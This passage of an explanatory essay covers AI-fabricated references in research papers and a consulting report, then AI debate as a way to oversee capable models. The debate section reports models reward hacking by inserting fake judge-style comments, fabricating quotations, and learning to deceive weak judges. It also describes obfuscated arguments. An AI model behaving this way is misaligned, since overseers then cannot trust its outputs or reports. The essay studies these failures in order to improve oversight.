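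Some genuine references fail any such search because of formatting errors or gaps in the databases. The researchers therefore measured how far the share of unmatched references had risen above its level before ChatGPT, and attributed the increase to AI. They did not label individual references as fake. By August 2025 the increase ranged from 0.21% of references on bioRxiv to 1.91% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities. Projected to the end of the year, the increase amounts to 146,932 invented references in 2025.

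The method works only if ordinary errors stayed about as common as before. If the databases fell behind as more papers appeared, some of the increase is unrelated to AI. But arXiv papers with more signs of AI writing also had more unmatched references, which supports the researchers' explanation.

Other studies count the papers with at least one invented reference.

| Papers | Share with an invented reference |
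|---|---|
| Biomedical articles in PubMed, 2025 | 0.22% |
| Biomedical articles in PubMed, first seven weeks of 2026 | 0.36% |
| NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference | 1.1% |
| Publications from five large publishers, 2025 | At least 1.6% |
| Three conferences on language technology, 2025 | 2.6% |

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University led the audit behind the PubMed figures, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) says the audit flagged a reference if its DOI or PubMed number (codes that identify an article) did not match the cited details and its title appeared in no major database. The audit found 4,046 such references. Zhao and colleagues estimate twice as many in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone.

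The audit's count is probably too low, because the team could verify only 97.1 million of 125.6 million references. The count also apparently leaves out references whose made-up DOI leads nowhere, and chatbots often make up DOIs. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the published account lacked details about how the audit used AI.

The 1.6% comes from *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), a feature in Nature. The checking company Grounded AI ranked more than 4,000 publications by risk, and Nature's journalists looked up suspicious references in the top 100. They confirmed at least one invalid reference in 65 of the publications, found that the flagged references in 22 were genuine, and could not decide about the other 13. More than a fifth of the warnings were therefore wrong, even among the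 publications ranked riskiest. The true share is higher than 1.6% if any of the few hundred other publications the tool considered risky also contain fake references.

False alarms were far more common in an audit of computing education papers. Researchers confirmed only 30 of 464 suspicious references as invented, according to *Testing Our Foundations* (2026). One of the 30 had a real title and the correct venue but the wrong authors, an error that a title search would miss.

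Estimates for the same conference can also differ widely. The NeurIPS figure in the table comes from the company GPTZero, which found invented references in 53 of 4,841 accepted papers (*HALLMARK*, 2026). *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) cites another check that found at least two probable fakes in about one in 20 papers from NeurIPS and a security conference. A "probable" fake may be a real paper missing from the databases.

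All the studies that cover several years find a steep rise. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) identified nearly 300 affected papers from 2024 and 2025 at the three language technology conferences, half of them from the most recent conference.

### Who notices an invented reference

Sometimes the person named in a fabricated reference catches it, as an opponent might in court. Google Scholar automatically notified Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse, that a dental journal had cited him, but he did not recognise the reference. He reported it in January 2026 on PubPeer, a website where people discuss published papers, and the journal corrected the article in March. One of the article's authors told Naddaf and Quill that ChatGPT had suggested the reference.

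Nobody gets such a message if the AI system also invented the author. Zhao and colleagues found that authors named in invented references were 22% less likely than those in real references to match an actual researcher's profile.

Publishers rarely act on fake references after publication. By February 2026, they had taken no action, such as a correction or retraction, on more than 98% of the articles in Topaz's audit. In the meantime, other people may copy the references. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for works that exist only as citations. Someone who looks up such a reference may take the entry as confirmation that the work is real, much as a lawyer may trust a fake case because it appeared in a court order.

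The researchers also worry that future models will learn these fakes from the papers they train on. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) offers some reassurance. Its test included 50 passages linked to a known published fake, and the models rarely repeated that fake. They usually invented a different one, so a blacklist of known fakes would catch few new ones.

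### Automated checks and bans

Existing safeguards miss most invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv get past its moderators, who do not set out to check reference lists. They also traced 2,241 bioRxiv papers with unmatched references to their published journal versions, which still contained 85.3% of the invented references. That figure excludes papers that journals rejected, so it probably overstates how many invented references journals miss. Grounded AI's chief executive told Naddaf and Quill that the company's tool flags about ten times as many references in submissions as in published work, which suggests that publishers stop many of them. However, he has a commercial interest in the tool, and researchers can submit a rejected paper to another journal.

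Software can check every submission for fabrication, which makes up for reviewers' lack of motive to do so. The check cited in *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* cost a few cents per paper. Such a tool is also easier to build for science than for courts, because large indexes of papers are free to search, while many American court decisions are easy to find only on the paid services Westlaw and Lexis.

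The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another leading AI conference, tried this for its 2026 edition. GPTZero screened more than 700,000 citations and flagged 9,000, about 1.3%, for people to check. About 1,000 manuscripts contained a flagged citation. The organisers rejected those in which they confirmed a hallucinated reference, but declined to tell Naddaf and Quill how many they rejected. *HALLMARK* adds that ICLR reported a significant rate of false alarms, so rejecting all 1,000 automatically would have been unfair to many authors.

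In *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references*, Spinellis considers such checks too difficult and error-prone. He would rather change how authors produce documents, so that AI cannot easily add a fake reference and anyone can easily check a real one.

Publishers respond differently when they find a fake in a submission. Springer Nature told Naddaf and Quill that it withdraws the paper. Sage and Taylor & Francis may let the authors revise it if the error does not affect the conclusions, and Wiley may ask the authors to clarify minor issues. Alison Johnston, who co-edits a political economy journal, rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. She does not let the authors resubmit the work.

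People disagree about whether one fake reference in a published paper justifies a retraction. Two former medical journal editors, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, say it does, because authors are responsible for the whole paper and retractions might make others check their references. Topaz would retract a paper if the fakes are central to its conclusions, which might be true of one paper where 18 of 30 references appeared to be fabricated. He prefers a correction for one or two incidental fakes, as in 91% of the papers his group found. A correction does the author little harm, so Bauchner and Rivara's policy would probably be a stronger deterrent, but it would also remove sound results from the literature because of a careless reference.

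arXiv punishes the author as well as the paper. In May 2026 it announced a one-year ban for people who submit AI output they have not checked. According to CERN Courier (2026), its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, set the threshold at "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation". Examples include nonexistent references and a chatbot's leftover instructions to the author. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that after the year is up, a reputable outlet must accept the author's papers before arXiv will take them.

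A researcher who relies on arXiv may fear this ban much more than a lawyer fears a $1,000 fine. The high threshold also protects authors from a database's mistakes. But the ban deters only if moderators find the fakes, and integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) doubt that arXiv can enforce it at scale. Running every reference list through a checker would raise the chance of detection more than a longer ban would.

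The threat may also mean less to newcomers, who have less reputation to lose. Among arXiv papers with invented references, the last-named authors had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than comparable authors, and about a third had published none. ICLR allows each person at most 20 submissions to its 2027 conference, and only one if they have never published at a major conference in the field. The organisers describe this as a way to limit the number of submissions, but it would also limit how many invented references one inexperienced author can send.

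### Papers their authors do not understand

A paper can have correct references and still contain a proof that its authors cannot explain. STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, wrote its 2027 rules to address this problem. Its program committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may use AI, but each author can submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and show the authors' names, and every submission needs a video in which an author explains the work.

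These rules put authors in a position more like that of a lawyer who has to answer a judge's questions. They are not aimed at fabrication, though, and an author who understands the proof could still cite a paper that doesn't exist. Publishing the names means a bad submission can hurt an author's reputation even if the conference rejects it. At ICLR, by contrast, submissions are anonymous, and the organisers reject any that reveal who wrote them. Anonymity protects unknown authors from prejudice, but it also lets careless authors avoid embarrassment in front of the reviewers.

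A video is a weaker check than a hearing because nobody can interrupt it with a question, and an author could read out an explanation that AI wrote. It is too early to say whether the rules improve the papers, but they have not kept the number of submissions down. The conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, up from about 800 in earlier years.

STOC 2026 offered authors an optional AI review of their mathematics, which the program committee did not see. A private check like this lets honest authors correct mistakes without hurting their chances of acceptance, but it does not stop anyone who ignores the result.

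### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

Consulting reports usually have no outside reviewers, and a client who has paid for a report and plans to use it gains little by discrediting it. In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the computer system that automates welfare penalties. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive.

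The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations looked at the footnotes before publication but did not notice the fakes. Emails it released show that on 1 July 2025, three days before the final report, an official sent Deloitte a list of 12 formatting problems, nine about broken links and three about page numbers.

Paoli (2025) reported in Fortune that Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, found errors in the published report and alerted the media. On 22 August a journalist asked the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations about two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who had confirmed that neither existed. The journalist also asked about a nonexistent journal article and a real one cited under a false title, according to the department's correspondence. Five days later the department received questions about a quotation attributed to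 "Justice Davis" in paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order. The judge's name was Davies, and the order had no such paragraphs.

Deloitte explained the errors in a letter of 2 September, which the Department of Finance later released. Staff had given ChatGPT and an in-house AI tool the full list of sources and the draft citations, and asked the tools to complete the citations in the right style. They had also used AI to shorten a summary of the court case. Staff had training in the limits of AI and reviewed the output, but they corrected only some of the errors. People who know that chatbots invent sources may still not expect it when they ask one to format citations.

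The department had agreed to let Deloitte use AI to analyse computer code. Deloitte wrote that it had told the department the cause of the citation errors, but Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary, replied that nobody had said the cause was AI. She demanded that Deloitte return the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the contract, and Deloitte did. In an apology that October, Deloitte (2025) admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

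Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a corrected version of the report on 3 October, then replaced it in February 2026 after more corrections, according to its page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

The original report had at least 138 footnotes. At five minutes each, looking them up would have taken eleven and a half hours and cost A$3,450 at A$300 an hour. Under the deterrence model used above for court fines, the refund alone makes this check worthwhile if the chance of having to pay the refund is above 3.5%. Deloitte's staff either thought the risk was lower or did not think about it.

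### What changed in the government's contracts

Australia already had suitable contract terms when the report came out. In March 2025, the Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal update no. 327* announced model clauses for suppliers who use AI and gave the example of a consultant using AI to prepare reports. But the government wrote the clauses mainly for digital services, and Deloitte had signed its contract three months before the announcement.

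The Department of Finance has since changed its templates for hiring management consultants. A government body must now choose whether to let consultants use AI. If it does, they must say which systems they plan to use and how, use only approved ones, check the quality of the output and keep detailed records. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix A* set a target of the end of 2025 for requiring these consultants to declare planned AI use, and early 2026 for clauses covering government contracts more generally. According to the Oberon Review, another planned clause would make contractors fully responsible for their work whether or not they use AI.

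Under the new terms, using an unapproved tool to format citations would breach the contract. Deloitte's own policy already required staff to tell the client about AI use, and they didn't, but a client can enforce a contract more easily than a firm's internal policy. The duty to keep records would also help settle a dispute like the one over what Deloitte told the department. None of these terms requires anyone outside the firm to look up the references. The department did so only after the scandal, when it checked each one. A client could instead check a random sample before paying the final instalment.

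The government can also stop hiring a firm. In December 2025 it was reviewing Deloitte's place on its list of approved suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025). The Department of Finance's *Integrity in Procurement* (2026) describes an earlier case, in which the government suspended McNair yellowSquares from the management consulting panel for about a year, until the company had strengthened its data checks and other controls. The same briefing says the finance minister reports to the Senate twice a year on consultancy contracts worth A$2 million or more, including whether any of them recorded a breach of the government's code of conduct for suppliers. The first three reports listed no breaches. Deloitte's contract for the welfare review was far too small to be included.

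### Faked photographs in insurance claims

An insurer loses money on every false claim it pays, so it has a strong reason to expose false claims. But it also decides whether each claim is valid, and a neutral person considers the evidence only if the claimant takes the dispute to a court or an ombudsman.

A driver can photograph an undamaged car door, have AI add a dent, and send the insurer the picture with an AI-generated repair bill. The insurer can call the garage to check the bill, but there is no public record of the door's condition to check the photo against. An inspector could usually tell whether the dent is real, but for a small claim the visit may cost more than the repair.

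Detection software is a weak substitute. The AI models that Tan and colleagues tested on photos like these missed nearly all the fakes from one of the best generators. An insurer can also require customers to take photos in its own app, which can record the time and place and sign the file, much like a provenance record. This stops customers from uploading an edited picture, but they can still photograph a picture on a screen, or photograph damage that happened before the policy began.

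Penalties depend on what the claimant lied about. Under the UK's Insurance Act 2015, an insurer does not have to pay a fraudulent claim and can end the policy from the date of the fraud. But in *Versloot Dredging v HDI Gerling* (2016), the UK Supreme Court ruled that a lie does not defeat a claim that would have been valid without it, so a driver who fakes a photo of a real dent might still get paid.

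As with fakes in court, a count of the ones that insurers detect would not show how many got through.

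## Can AI systems that argue against each other expose false claims?

People who check an AI system's work usually have no opposing side to help them. In 2018, three researchers at OpenAI proposed supplying one through AI debate, in which two AI systems argue for competing answers to a question and a less capable or less well-informed judge decides which is right. The judge can be a person or a weaker AI system. The method is meant for AI systems whose work people can no longer check on their own. In experiments so far, it has helped most when the debaters could show the judge evidence they could not fake.

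### Why lying should be harder

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a debate between two AI systems. Each system states an answer, the two take turns making short statements, and a judge picks a winner. Training rewards each system for winning.

"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which two AI systems, Alice and Bob, debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to decide whether Bob's last point is right, rather than compare everything about the two places.

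The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this is true in a given setting. They also prove that a judge who can do only quick calculations could settle any problem in PSPACE by using debates between ideal debaters with unlimited computing power. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

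One experiment tested debate between AI systems using handwritten digits. The judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels of each digit. It identified 59.4% of the digits correctly when the pixels were random, and 88.9% when two programs chose the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. Accuracy fell to 74.4% when the program arguing for a false digit did not have to commit to one in advance.

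The programs could choose which pixels to reveal but could not fake any. Debate needs some evidence that the programs cannot fake, because arguing about whether a coin landed heads is useless if the judge never sees the coin.

### The quotation tool

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had AI debaters argue about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only a question about it and two possible answers. Each debater defended one answer for three rounds. For comparison, some judges questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time.

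| What the judge had | AI judges correct | Human judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| The question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| One AI adviser | 54% | 78% |
| Two AI debaters | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 92.5% | 89% (from an earlier study) |

More persuasive debaters made the AI judges more accurate, while more persuasive advisers made them less accurate. This result supports the 2018 claim, at least for these stories.

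When a debater quoted the story, a program also searched the text and marked the quotation as verified if it found an exact match. The researchers told the judges to trust only verified quotations. The program adds a technical defence to the adversarial procedure, and it works like a citation checker that searches a court decision for the words a brief attributes to it.

Without the tool, an AI judge became less accurate, both in debates and with a single adviser, because whoever defended the wrong answer could lie more easily. The judge did best when it saw only quotations, without arguments. Of the human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations. But AI judges sometimes believed unverified quotations despite the instruction.

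A verified quotation can still mislead if the debater leaves out the passage that contradicts it, but in a debate the opponent can quote that passage. Khan and colleagues found that in 74% of the human judges' mistakes with a single adviser, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from the adviser. In debates, the most common reason for judges' mistakes was that the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, which happened in 67% of cases.

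The tool keeps debaters from inventing evidence, and their opponents bring up what they leave out. This is close to the situation Milgrom and Roberts analysed, in which parties can withhold facts but not fake them. However, the tool doesn't catch false paraphrases. It would have passed the corrected brief in *Leiske*, which dropped the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions.

### When the judge has only the arguments

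The judges in the story experiment lacked a text, but a person overseeing a very capable AI system may lack the skill to follow its work. Results are weaker in that case. A 2024 study led by Zachary Kenton of Google DeepMind tested debates both with and without information that the debaters had and the judge didn't. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026). But when the debaters had no hidden information, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) note in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

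Carro and colleagues tested debate on ten little-known scientific and technological topics. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a large gain but still not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy did not improve with a single adviser.

Results for AI judges were mixed. In one version of the test, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 78.9%, a fall that could be due to chance.

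One explanation is that a judge gains little from a critic who knows no more than the judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. They also describe a 2025 comparison of four oversight games, where debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in skill. In all four games, oversight succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

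### Training a model to win debates

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used debate to train a model, as the 2018 proposal intended. The model solved maths problems, and a weaker model judged whether each answer was right. The judge's verdict set the reward, so the solver could also raise its score by exploiting the judge's mistakes (reward hacking).

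Without an opponent, the solver learned to insert comments made to look like the judge's or a critic's, and its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. By 60% of the way through training, it inserted such comments almost every time.

The researchers then had the same model also act as a critic, which was rewarded when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and stayed high as training continued. A model trained with the correct answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

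The critic exploited the judge too. In early trials with no word limit, it won almost every time by writing long objections, so the researchers capped their length. When they weakened the judge by restricting its reasoning, the critic "routinely fabricates direct quotes", and the judge was easily swayed. The judge had the text of the problem and the solution, so a simple text search like Khan's tool could probably have exposed many of these quotations. Letting the solver reply helped, and the judge went back to examining the mathematics.

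### False arguments that nobody can pin down

The 2018 argument assumes that an honest debater can find the flaw in a false case. Sometimes the debater knows there is a flaw but can't locate it. Beth Barnes described this problem, known as obfuscated arguments, in 2020 after it appeared in debates between people.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with prime numbers. Suppose a very large number is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. In a debate, Alice falsely claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but not which. If he challenges the wrong range, Alice wins. If Alice splits the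 challenged range into ten in each of five rounds, and one of the ten claims is false each time, Bob's chance of guessing right in every round is 1 in 100,000.

Their solution, prover-estimator debate, no longer requires Bob to find the flaw:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question and breaks her argument into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each claim is to be true.
3. Alice picks a claim for which she thinks Bob's probability is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
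4. They repeat the process on that claim until it is simple enough for a person to judge. Alice earns more the further off Bob was, but only if she named the right direction.

Suppose one of Alice's 100 claims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 99% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one. Bob's estimate for that claim was off by only one percentage point, so she earns almost nothing and can no longer profit from a flaw that neither of them can find.

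This works only if an honest Alice can answer all the smaller questions correctly and Bob has somewhat more computing power than Alice. The amount he needs grows very fast with the number of claims per step, so that number has to stay small. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one.

The argument must also be stable, meaning that small doubts about individual claims cannot overturn the conclusion. If each claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion may have at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, where ρ is fairly small. Suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies do. The conclusion fails only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong, which gives ρ = 4. If each study has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 20% chance of being wrong.

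An argument that needs all 30 of its claims to be true has ρ = 30. Even if each claim has only a 3.3% chance of being wrong, the conclusion can still be certain to be false, because exactly one of the 30 may be wrong, with each equally likely to be the wrong one. The method rejects such arguments even when they are correct. A corrected version of the paper, released in July 2026, fixes an error in the original definition of stability.

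Brown-Cohen and colleagues give legal arguments as an example of stable arguments. That description fits a dispute over which side has more evidence, but much legal argument is fragile in the way this method penalises. A plaintiff usually has to prove every element of a claim, and a missed deadline can defeat an otherwise strong case, as Avianca argued in *Mata*.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the method and makes honesty the best strategy on every question. Bob now either shows that Alice's argument is too fragile, in which case she loses, or challenges one of her claims at random. Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the papers in a field support her, when fewer than half do. Then at least a quarter of the papers she counts as support don't support her, so one random check has at least a 25% chance of catching her, and ten checks raise that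 to about 94%.

Long arguments still take many runs to check. If each paper's support rests on a similar argument, and so on for three layers, the guaranteed chance of catching a lie in one run is only 1 in 64, and Bob would need about 190 runs to guarantee a 95% chance. Li and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better if it can use human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers.

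### How debate compares with a court

Irving and colleagues call legal arguments a useful analogy, because experts in court explain technical matters to judges and jurors who lack their knowledge. They also note that a lawyer has to argue the client's side, while their debaters may choose any answer, even the same one, so nobody is forced to lie. The experiments with stories and unfamiliar topics instead assigned one debater the wrong answer, which makes them more like a trial. The comparisons below of penalties, reputation and shared errors go beyond what Irving and colleagues wrote.

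In the 2018 proposal, the judge automatically votes against a debater caught in a lie, according to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). Losing the debate is more like the default judgment in *Flycatcher* than a $1,000 fine. Training also reaches every debater, whereas many lawyers never hear about a colleague's sanction. But training rewards a lie just as much as a true statement if the judge believes it, so a debater trained against a gullible judge gets better at deceiving that judge.

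Instructions to be honest did little to change this. Kenton and colleagues told some critics to confirm correct solutions and others to make the strongest case against every solution. After training, both groups behaved the same way and looked for faults, because only winning earned a reward. A court that requires certificates but never punishes false ones might likewise find that the requirement has little effect.

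An AI debater also has no licence or career to lose. A judge who catches a lawyer using a fake citation can read that lawyer's next brief more carefully, but an AI debate normally starts with no record of earlier ones. The developer can retrain or withdraw the model, which is a stronger remedy than suspending a lawyer, but only after someone notices the problem.

Judges in both settings can fall for a well-presented false case. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each judged an AI debate about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to add jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or an emphasis on information the judge had seen first. These changes shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether or not it was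 right. The effect may be smaller for ordinary rhetoric, because the researchers kept only rewritten debates that had already swayed at least one AI judge.

Carro and colleagues tested jury-like panels of judges. A weighted vote raised human accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no kind of panel significantly helped AI judges. When panels of the same kind of judge discussed a case, a minority with the right answer gave in more often than a minority with the wrong one. In diverse panels, a minority with the wrong answer gave in more often.

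Lack of diversity may also be a problem for the debaters, because two copies of one model may share a false belief that neither will object to. The lawyers in *Withers* missed each other's fake cases for a different reason, but the judge was left just as uninformed. Experiments that assign one debater the right answer can't show how often this happens, because that debater has to object to the false answer even if the model would otherwise have given it. Using models from different developers might reduce shared errors. But Irving and colleagues want debaters of equal strength, and suggest using the same model for both, because a much stronger debater could tell lies that its opponent can't refute.
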